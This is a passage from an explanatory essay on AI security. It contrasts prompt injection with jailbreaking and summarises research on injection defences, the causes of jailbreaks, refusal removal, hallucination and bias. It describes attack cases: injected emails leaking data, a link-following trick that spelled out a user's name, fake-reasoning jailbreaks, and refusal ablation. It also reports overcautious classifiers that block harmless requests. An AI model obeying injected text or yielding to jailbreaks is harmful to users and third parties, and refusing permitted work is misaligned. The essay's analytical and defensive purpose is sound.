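When Schulhoff wrote the HackAPrompt paper, he regarded jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. He changed his mind in 2024, after a discussion on X involving Goodside, Willison and Greshake. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), he proposed that an attack is prompt injection if it overrides the developer's instructions in the prompt. A jailbreak gets past the model's safety measures, and can do so even when the prompt contains no developer instructions.

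Willison (2024) had complained a few months earlier that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, separate the two by their targets. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if it targets an application that joins untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters in the model itself.

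Schulhoff gives the example of a website that recommends books. The developer's prompt asks for a book to suit a certain person, whom the visitor is supposed to describe. One visitor instead types an instruction to ignore that request and write a threat. This is prompt injection under both tests, because the visitor overrides the developer's prompt and the software has combined that prompt with the visitor's text.

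The tests are harder to apply when a user talks a commercial chatbot with a system prompt into writing something forbidden. The software has again joined the user's text to the developer's, so Willison's joining condition cannot settle the matter, and he has to ask what the attack targeted. For Schulhoff, the same words are an injection if the developer put the ban in the system prompt and a jailbreak if the developer trained it into the model.

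Schulhoff's test also fits Alice's email assistant badly. If the system prompt contains only an instruction to help with email, the stranger's instruction overrides Alice's request but may leave the developer's instructions intact. Willison's joining test works here, as long as Alice's request counts as trusted text.

Damianakis and Psounis avoid this problem by counting the user's instructions as well. They write the model's input as *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the system prompt, *u* is the user's message and *d* is everything the system retrieves, such as web pages and emails. The attacker inserts a text *x* into *u* (direct injection) or *d* (indirect injection). The attack succeeds if the response *R* achieves the attacker's objective *O* while violating either the rules in *s* or the original intent of *u*. The attacker looks for the text with the highest probability of success:

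$$\sup_{x \in V^k} \Pr_{R \sim \text{LLM}(T(C,x))}\big[\text{Judge}(R, O) = \text{true}\big]$$

Here *V^k* is the set of all texts of *k* tokens, *T* puts *x* into the context, and the judge decides whether the attack worked. The formula takes the worst case over the attacker's choices, as adversarial risk does for images, but it limits only the length of the text.

Under this definition, the book site's visitor and Alice's stranger both carry out injections, but jailbreaking a model that has no instructions to override does not count as injection. Damianakis and Psounis also summarise how AI companies rank the parts of a context: the developer outranks the user, and retrieved documents and tool outputs have no authority. Indirect injection is therefore the clearer case of a broken trust boundary, because the stranger had no authority to instruct the model, while the visitor had some and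 exceeded it.

### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

An injection can succeed without doing much harm. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) isolates the harm by comparing the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both have the same safeguards and carry out the same plan, which a trusted planner fixes before either agent reads anything untrusted. The only difference is that the reference agent never obeys untrusted text.

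Take two runs of an agent, *r*₁ and *r*₂, in which the user's secrets are *σ*₁ and *σ*₂. The attacker does exactly the same things in both runs. If the attacker nevertheless observes something different, the agent has leaked information about the secrets:

$$\text{Sec}(r_1)=\sigma_1,\quad \text{Sec}(r_2)=\sigma_2,\quad \text{Act}(r_1)=\text{Act}(r_2),\quad \text{Obs}(r_1)\neq\text{Obs}(r_2)$$

The real agent is "relatively secure" if the reference agent can also leak every pair of secrets the real one leaks, though perhaps in response to a different message.

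Suppose Alice's account number is 1111 in one run and 2222 in the other, and the stranger's email is the same in both. The assistant opens a web address containing the number, so the stranger's log differs between the runs. The reference agent opens no web addresses when it summarises mail, so it cannot leak the number. The real assistant therefore fails the test.

Suppose Alice has told her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A stranger orders it to send the calendar without requesting a meeting, and it obeys. This is an injection by Damianakis and Psounis's definition, because Alice did not intend the assistant to do this. But the assistant passes Dongol's test, because the stranger could have got the same calendar with a genuine request. If another injection makes the assistant send a password reset code as well, it fails the test.

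The test can be too lenient. Suppose an agent reads one guess at a secret number and replies "right" or "wrong", and an injection makes it send the number itself. For any two numbers, some guess would tell them apart, so the reference agent can leak the difference between any pair and the injection counts as harmless. But the injection reveals the whole number, when an ordinary guess would reveal only whether that guess was right. Dongol therefore adds a stricter version, in which the message sent to the reference agent may not depend on the secrets.

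The framework covers only leaks, so an injection that deletes Alice's mail falls outside it. It also excludes agents whose model chooses each action as it goes, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow.

### Role confusion

Markers in a model's context assign each passage a role, such as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines why these markers fail to stop injections. A model that obeys instructions in a web page might represent the page's role correctly and follow them anyway, or it might represent the page as if it came from the user.

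To find out, they wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in five different role markers, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. When they applied it to a conversation about gardening, the style of the text mattered far more than its label. On average, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the entire conversation was marked as user text.

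The results were much the same in four models with messages from real users. Even when text in a user's style was inside tool markers, the probe gave it an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text. An instruction hidden in a web page reaches an agent in this form. The results also suggest that David C goes slightly too far in saying that models make no distinction between instructions and data. The probe could learn the markers, so the models do represent the difference, but an attacker can make data pass for an instruction by imitating the right style.

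Ye and colleagues then tested whether this confusion makes attacks succeed. They took 313 harmful requests that six models almost always refused, and added fake reasoning in the style of each model's own. About 60% of these attacks worked. Absurd reasons for complying, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones. When another model reworded the fake reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the style, average success fell from 61% to 10%. Rewording may change more than style, but the probe's average probability that the fake text was the model's own reasoning also fell, from 79% to 29%.

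In that experiment the attacker was the user, so the fall from 61% to 10% doesn't measure attacks like the stranger's email. In a separate experiment, closer to the email case, agents had to summarise web pages that contained an order to upload a secret file. Over 1,000 attempts, Ye and colleagues varied the text around the order but left the order unchanged. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe gave the order the lowest probability of being user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it gave the highest.

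This is good evidence that role confusion contributes to prompt injection, at least in the models studied. It is less certain that role confusion explains most injections, because the study covered only four models, with 20 to 120 billion weights each, and left open whether other families of attack work the same way.

### Training a model to resist

Developers train models to give the system prompt and the user priority over text from tools. They may also mark untrusted text, a technique called spotlighting. Ye and colleagues think such defences mostly teach a model to recognise familiar attacks. A model that only recognises known patterns may fail on a newly phrased instruction in a web page, which a model that represented roles correctly could ignore.

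Evidence from adaptive attacks fits this view. Willison's *Prompt injection* (2025) describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks. SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, let through 5% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of attacks that adapted to it. Spotlighting let through 28% of the fixed attacks and 99% of the adaptive ones.

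Training can still make successful attacks much rarer, and newer models have done far better in some tests, but it can't guarantee that the next attack will fail. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). That level of protection may be acceptable for a newsletter summariser with no private data or tools, but it is a poor basis for giving an assistant access to someone's bank account.

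### Limiting what obedience can do

The alternative is to accept that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and to design the rest of the system to limit the harm. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant into a privileged model, which can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. The privileged model can ask for a summary of an email and have the software display it, but it refers to the email and the summary by variable names and never reads either. Willison called this "a terrible solution" because it is awkward to build and rules out many useful features, though he thought it might be the best available.

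The split stops a hostile email from adding a tool call, but the email can still corrupt the quarantined model's answer. If that model can also read Alice's private notes, it may copy them into an answer that the assistant then sends to the attacker.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, defends against prompt injection by tracking where data comes from. A trusted planner writes the steps of the task as a program in a restricted form of Python. The software that runs the program tags each value with its origin and checks those tags against a policy before every tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with an ordinary sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and connections. If the sandbox permits email, an injection can still cause the program to send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message based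 on where its contents came from.

Dongol modelled these tags with a fixed plan and proved that they prevent leaks however the quarantined model behaves, provided that the attacker cannot see refused requests. In this example, however, the system also refused the honest reply. The tags can also miss a leak if the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so either message passes the check, but the choice between them can reveal something about Alice's notes. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to prevent this, but Dongol did not analyse it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python make it hard to establish strong guarantees about data flow.

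A simpler design withdraws dangerous tools when the agent reads anything untrusted. Dongol proved that this works for every fixed plan if the system withdraws all the tools an injection could call and never gives them back. The proof, which the proof-checking program Isabelle verified, assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the secrets do not affect when the model follows an injection. It covers the content and order of the messages an attacker sees, but not their timing. The system must also withdraw the tools before the agent reads any untrusted text. If the agent reads the email first and loses its sending tool afterwards, an injected call can run in between.

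Alice's summariser works just as well under this rule, because it does not need to open web addresses to write a summary. An assistant that has to answer the email could no longer do so. Dongol's test does not detect that loss, because the reference agent loses the same tool, and a system that blocked every action would pass easily. Developers therefore have to measure usefulness separately.

Another option is to have Alice approve each message. She has to read and approve the exact text, because if she approves only the use of the sending tool, an injected call can use that approval to send something else. People are not very good at checking such requests. In a study by Anthropic that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command while working with a coding agent, and only 13.6% refused.

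Willison recommends running agents that write and execute code in a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords or keys. A sandbox works regardless of why the code is harmful, so it also helps against attacks that are not prompt injections. In August 2026 Johann Rehberger got the coding agent Claude Code to unpack an archive and run ordinary code that loaded a malicious file from it. Willison later acknowledged that the agent had not mistaken any text for an instruction, but a sandbox would still have limited the damage.

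These protections can fail when their rules leave gaps. Claude's chat assistant could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and instructions for the assistant to spell out the user's name by following the links. The sequence of visits revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting the assistant follow links on pages it had opened.

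OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026, also limits outgoing requests. OpenAI states that the mode does not keep injections out of the material ChatGPT reads, and that they can still affect the accuracy of an answer. The other designs have the same limitation. A stranger who cannot get Alice's mail out of the system may still be able to make the summary omit an urgent message or misstate the amount on a bill.

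## Jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the person using the model, who gets it to answer a request that the developer meant it to refuse. Alice, by contrast, was the victim when the stranger attacked her assistant by email. Many jailbreaks harm nobody, and when one does, the person harmed is usually outside the conversation. Schulhoff counts jailbreaking as AI security, but this is easier to dispute than the same claim about prompt injection.

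*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a successful jailbreak in terms that testers can apply. Let *P* be a request for something the developer trained the model to avoid. The attacker submits a modified prompt, *P′*, and the attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to *P*. The attacker has only an ordinary chat window, and cannot see the weights or change the system prompt. The answer doesn't have to be correct or useful, so a successful attack shows that the model failed to refuse, but not that anyone is in more danger.

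### Why refusals fail

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks, both from how developers train models. They called one of them "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict, so that refusing would go against much of what the model has learned.

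They called the other cause "mismatched generalization". A model acquires its abilities from an enormous and varied body of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it has abilities that the refusal training never covered. If a harmful request depends on one of those abilities, the model may understand it well enough to answer but fail to refuse because the request looks nothing like the examples.

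To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues used them to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models in 2023. The attacks worked on all 32 requests in a set drawn from the companies' own red teaming, although the companies had already trained against requests of that kind. When the researchers changed only the part of an attack that was supposed to create the conflict between goals, GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers, which is better evidence about causes than the attacks' success. They also argued that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, because the conflict comes from the training goals and a larger model may have more abilities that refusal training doesn't cover.

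This is still a leading explanation, though *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds evidence for mismatched generalization by showing that attacks a model resists individually can succeed when combined.

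*HARC* (2026) measures two patterns of activity inside a model during an attack, one associated with recognising harm and the other with refusing. The two are separable, so a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. In one attack, the refusal pattern was weak while the model read the prompt, but the harm pattern remained. In another, the harm pattern was weak and the refusal pattern remained. A third attack weakened both, so that the prompt looked much like a harmless one. Except in the third attack, both patterns were strong once the model had started to answer, but by then it was too late for the model to refuse. A separate filter on the output could still stop such an answer, which is a good reason not to rely on refusal training alone.

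### The case for calling it security

In a jailbreak, the user is an adversary who deliberately tries to bypass the provider's controls. The provider has trained the model to withhold something the user wants, and perhaps added filters. Rescorla puts jailbreaks under security because the user and the provider are on opposite sides, and they also count as security under Lin and colleagues' test of intent.

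Companies also handle jailbreaks much as they handle software flaws. They invite outsiders to report them, fix what they can, and try to rank them by severity. Xander Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found ways to jailbreak every leading model it tested, though some models now take far more work. Davies is mainly concerned with "universal" jailbreaks, which can reliably get a model to help with a long harmful project and are much more serious than a single toxic reply.

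In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it.

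### The case against

A jailbreaker usually doesn't read anyone else's data, enter anyone's account or damage any machine, and gets only text. Stumpp, by contrast, got a secret key from MathGPT. The asset under attack in a jailbreak seems to be the developer's policy. According to his Learn Prompting article, Schulhoff used to think of jailbreaking roughly this way, as tricking a chatbot into breaking a company's terms of service.

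Such policies can protect the public, but also a company's reputation or a government's version of history. Rescorla mentions Chinese models that refuse to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. A student who gets one of these models to describe the massacre has jailbroken it by Wei and colleagues' definition. The model's control has failed, though few historians would call the description harmful.

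Even when a policy protects the public, the text a jailbreak produces usually hurts nobody until someone acts on it. Testers also have no formal definition of a harmful answer, so they rely on judgement. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, used a panel of five AI judges and counted an attack as successful only if at least four agreed.

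Schulhoff thinks that many companies can ignore jailbreaks. In the Lenny's Podcast interview, he recommended no defence for a simple chatbot that answers questions about a company's documents, has no tools and sees only the data of the person using it. A malicious user might get it to write hate speech or dangerous instructions, but could get the same from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. An embarrassing screenshot would prove little, since anyone can edit a web page in their own browser to show a conversation that never happened.

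This is sensible advice for a shop, because a determined user can go elsewhere. It doesn't apply to a company whose model can do things that no other available model can. Schulhoff allows for this large exception when he describes the damage from chatbots as limited, "assuming they don't invent a new bioweapon". The victims of such a weapon would be people who had never used the chatbot, and the model would need no tools or private data to help make it.

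Many controls also guard against what somebody does later. A pharmacist asks for a prescription because of what people might do with the drug at home. Someone who forges a prescription has defeated that control without stealing anyone's data. How serious the bypass is depends on the later harm and on what the attacker could have done without it.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks takes circumstances into account. One of its examples is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw at the time, the jailbreak would rate above zero. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output would rate zero today. The lack of a fixed definition of harm is therefore less of a problem for the case that jailbreaks are a security issue, because severity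 can depend on circumstances even if the bypass itself is clear.

### Someone who wants weapon instructions

Victor asks a chatbot how to build a weapon that could kill many people. It refuses, and Victor keeps changing the prompt until it answers. Victor is the adversary. Like the visitor to the book site, he had some authority to instruct the model and exceeded it. The provider had limited that authority to protect people outside the conversation. This is a security failure, and the narrow definition correctly classifies it as one.

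Suppose instead that the chatbot answers Victor's first, straightforward request. He gets the same instructions and is just as dangerous, but there was no jailbreak by Wei and colleagues' definition because he bypassed nothing. Rescorla's division still puts the case under security, because the user is malicious. A developer would need to know which version happened, because a jailbreak calls for repairing an existing refusal, while this case calls for adding a missing one.

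It may be unclear whether a real case involved a jailbreak. Schulhoff gave the example of a truck bombing in Las Vegas that the perpetrator had used ChatGPT to plan. He described this as something like a jailbreak, but admitted that he did not know whether the perpetrator had needed to trick the model.

### Someone who rephrases an innocent question

Nadia asks a chatbot how to kill a frozen program on her computer. A clumsy filter refuses because of the word "kill", so she rewords the question and gets her answer. On the surface, she has done the same as Victor. Rescorla points out that unpredictable refusals give ordinary users a reason to reword their prompts.

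This case has no adversary. The developer never meant to withhold the answer, so Nadia crossed no boundary, and her second prompt corrected the system's mistake. The refusal was a capability problem, because the filter could not tell a frozen program from a person. Victor and Nadia want different things, and the developer meant to forbid his request but not hers, but a system that sees only their prompts may have difficulty distinguishing them.

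The case becomes harder when a developer refuses harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests about cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers have a "safety margin", meaning they also block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. A user who gets a harmless request past them has evaded a control that was working as intended but obtained nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak.

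A dispute over one such case took Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks. Researchers at Amazon asked Fable 5 and two other Claude models to review flawed code for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code, and through several manual steps turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

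Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the researchers' paper, argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that there had been no bypass. Defenders need to find flaws, fix them and test the repairs, and no developer could remove a model's ability to do this without making it worse at defence. Willison (2026) agreed that treating this as a jailbreak was absurd. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Amazon was mainly worried that the model would write "proofs of concept", which demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic confirmed that Fable 5 had produced one, but every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

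Moussouris is right that the researchers got little that could help an attacker. Her claim that they bypassed nothing is harder to accept, because Fable 5 had refused one request and then helped with a closely related one. It is probably fairest to say that they got past a control but gained almost nothing. Anthropic's scale covers such cases by giving a rating of zero to a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities.

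To fix this, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests from people like Nadia during routine programming. When this happens, Fable 5's users see a notice and a less capable model answers instead. A mistaken refusal like this is an ordinary failure with no attacker involved, but it happens only because the developer was trying to stop attackers.

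### Someone who removes refusals from a downloaded model

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own hardware. Tom downloads one and alters it so that it no longer refuses anything. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on a single internal feature, which someone with access to the weights could remove. Rescorla reports that removing refusals from current models is fairly easy and reduces their ability only a little, and that altered copies of popular models are already widely available. Tom can also leave out any filters the developer would have run alongside the model.

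If Tom wants to write violent fiction or study how the model works, it is hard to find an adversary. He runs his own copy of the model on his own computer and controls the system prompt. He is like someone who removes the manufacturer's restrictions from a phone they own. If he wants to build a weapon, he is as dangerous as Victor, but he still hasn't broken into anything, because the developer gave him that control along with the model.

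Tom's alteration is not a jailbreak by Wei and colleagues' definition, which assumes the attacker has only a chat window. It also falls outside the usual scope of the narrow definition of AI security, which mainly covers attacks through the model's input. Some researchers still treat people like Tom as adversaries and try to build models that stay safe even after someone retrains them. The motivation, as Rando and colleagues explain, is that no attack can extract knowledge a model does not have.

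For open models, the developer's main safeguard is deciding what to release. Nobody can recall the weights once they are public, and Rescorla notes that a model that seems safe today may become vulnerable when people find better ways to remove its refusals.

### Misuse without a jailbreak

A criminal may not need a jailbreak, because the model may not refuse the request. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model, so with a few exceptions nobody can judge it from the model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks its recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which isn't given to the model, so a model could refuse to write all phishing emails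 only by refusing to write any emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biological weapons and disinformation. A bioterrorist would mostly ask about ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of never helping one. A propagandist could have a model summarise true news stories accurately and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Students who cheat on homework present a similar problem, because the model lacks the context to identify the question as homework.

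None of these people needs a jailbreak, and Narayanan and Kapoor set jailbreaks aside as "potentially fixable", so their argument leaves open whether jailbreaking is a security matter. It does show that a perfect defence against jailbreaks would guarantee little, since a model with an attack success rate of zero would still write the phishing email. They also use the word "safety" for deliberate misuse, though many people who use the narrow definition of security would draw the line between safety and security differently.

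Attackers can exploit the same lack of context against models that do refuse. In the interview, Schulhoff described a group that used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in a cyberattack. The group got around the agent's defences largely by making separate requests that each seemed legitimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed where criminals use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Companies that host models can also review an account's past requests, since hundreds of them together may reveal a purpose that no single request does. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, which they want the model itself to refuse to produce.

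Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes elsewhere, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed exceptions, so the disagreement is about how many there are.

More capable models have probably added some cases where withholding help matters. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about biological weapons relied on the information being easy to find online and the remaining steps being hard. That reasoning is weaker for a model like Mythos 5, which, according to Anthropic, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Nobody could get that help from a search engine, so withholding it had a real benefit.

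But Anthropic's account of its classifiers supports the claim that models lack context. Security professionals break into their clients' systems to find weaknesses, using the same methods as criminals. Anthropic writes that the difference is who does the work and "under what authorization", which a prompt cannot reliably establish. It therefore set Fable 5's classifiers to block such work until it has better ways to restrict access to people it trusts, and initially gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of approved partners. Fable 5 would refuse a professional outside that group who had a client's written permission to break in, just as it would refuse a criminal.

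## Why hallucination, bias and arithmetic errors are classed elsewhere

The case for keeping these failures out of AI security is a short argument:

1. A security failure requires an adversary who exploits a weakness.
2. Hallucination, bias and arithmetic errors occur in ordinary use, with no adversary.
3. They are therefore not security failures, unless someone exploits them.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. It includes an exception because attackers can sometimes exploit an error the model would have made anyway. The premise about ordinary use is a factual claim that we can test by examining what causes each failure. The premise about adversaries is largely a choice of definition, so its usefulness matters more than its truth.

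### Hallucination

In May 2025 Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and three colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Nobody was trying to trick the model, and the instruction should have made it less likely to guess.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to both stages of training. In the main stage, the developer adjusts the model until its output resembles the training text. A model can learn to spell words it has rarely encountered because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the model can't infer it from the rest of the text.

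They turned this idea into a formula by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Take a pile of statements, half from error-free training text and half random errors. A language model assigns each statement a probability, so it can do the sorting if we count every statement above a certain probability as valid. Let err_iiv be the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"), and let err be the share of errors in what the model itself writes. Then

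$$\text{err} \geq 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong responses. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies, and the usual training method pushes it towards zero. If a model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements, at least about 19% of the birthday statements it writes will be wrong.

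For facts with no pattern, Kalai and colleagues also give a simpler estimate, based on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model without fine-tuning should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026) also treats it as well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rare in their training text. This is a particular problem in medicine and law, where many terms are rare and many users don't know enough to notice a mistake.

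Hallucination is not inevitable, however. A program that answered from a fixed list, used a calculator for arithmetic and responded "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Fine-tuning could bring a language model closer to this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, so a fluent fabrication can get a higher rating than an honest "I don't know".

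Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a 90% threshold, the penalty is nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while a model with a 95% chance would gain half a point.

Some tests already penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must answer about 12% wrongly.

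The test also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. For Claude Fable 5.2 that is about 12 out of 21, or 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) places it among the models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it gets at most about 2.3% of all the questions wrong. Someone who can check a model's answers may find Claude Fable 5.2 more useful than Gemini 4 Carbon, and someone who can't may prefer the reverse. A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge, though, since the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to a very small model, LFM3-1.7B.

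Models have improved quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best scored only slightly above zero on an earlier version of the test. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 67 understates the progress.

Invented references are also very rare in the newest models, according to a 2026 study by Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford, which Губайловский describes in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"). The researchers collected 50 widely cited quirks and flaws of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, then gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the flaws had practically disappeared in newer models.

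Even so, Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. Both findings can be true because the tracker counts cases, and its total can rise as more lawyers use AI even if each answer is less likely to contain an invented citation. Some lawyers may also use older or cheaper models.

### Arithmetic errors

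Earlier language models often got sums wrong, partly because the software that splits a model's input into tokens can cut long numbers in awkward places. It might split 1234567 into 123, 45 and 67, but 234567 into 234 and 567. People add long numbers in columns, with units under units and tens under tens. These pieces don't line up that way, so the model has to learn what each one is worth in each position.

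Many models also had to write the answer immediately, from left to right and without a calculator. The first digits of a sum can depend on the last ones. For example, 54,998 + 1 is 54,999, but 54,998 + 2 is 55,000. The model therefore had to work out every carry before it wrote the first digit. Memorising answers would not have been enough, because there are 810 billion ways to pair two six-digit numbers.

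Splitting text into tokens also makes it harder to count letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, a word it might receive as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Writing out the steps helps with sums for the same reason. A calculator or a short program is more reliable, which is why MathGPT had GPT-3 write code.

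Arithmetic errors are easy to measure because each question has one right answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a question counted only if the model answered it correctly every time, over repeated runs and closely related versions. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, and the best model from Google, whose researchers created the test, came third (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

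This is good evidence that capable models are still inconsistent on easy tasks, but weak evidence about arithmetic. Only 12 of the 544 questions test general arithmetic, and 73% of the wrong answers came from problems with visual perception, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

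Current models can usually do simple arithmetic, especially when they write out the steps or use a tool. The Stanford study found that newer models almost always count the Rs in "strawberry" correctly, which even strong models used to get wrong.

### Bias

A system is biased if it treats people differently because of their group when the group should make no difference. One common cause is skewed training data. The system may make more mistakes about members of a group if the data contain few examples from it, and it may learn to repeat any stereotypes or unfair decisions in the data.

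A single answer rarely shows that a system is biased, so testers compare many answers. They might submit 1,000 CVs to a model that screens job applications, then resubmit them with only the names changed to suggest another group. If the model shortlists 300 the first time and 240 the second, the names have probably affected its decisions, even though each of the 760 rejections in the second round could look reasonable on its own.

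An overall error rate can hide bias against a small group. Suppose 95% of a system's users belong to one group and 5% to another, and the system misjudges 2% of the first group and 20% of the second. The overall error rate is only 2.9%, although the smaller group's error rate is ten times the larger group's.

In the Stanford study, the flaws that disappeared did so about 16 months on average after a paper first described them. Models stopped reasoning at excessive length about simple arithmetic within a month and a half, while the stereotype of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years. This suggests some biases are harder to remove than errors with a clear right answer. But it is only one stereotype, and a stereotyped description doesn't show how the same models would treat Black women in job or loan decisions.

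Developers can reduce bias with more balanced data, further training and separate measurements for each group. Greater accuracy helps when a system makes more mistakes about one group. But it can increase bias when the data record unfair decisions, because a model that predicts those decisions more accurately also reproduces more of their unfairness.

### Capability problems with safety consequences

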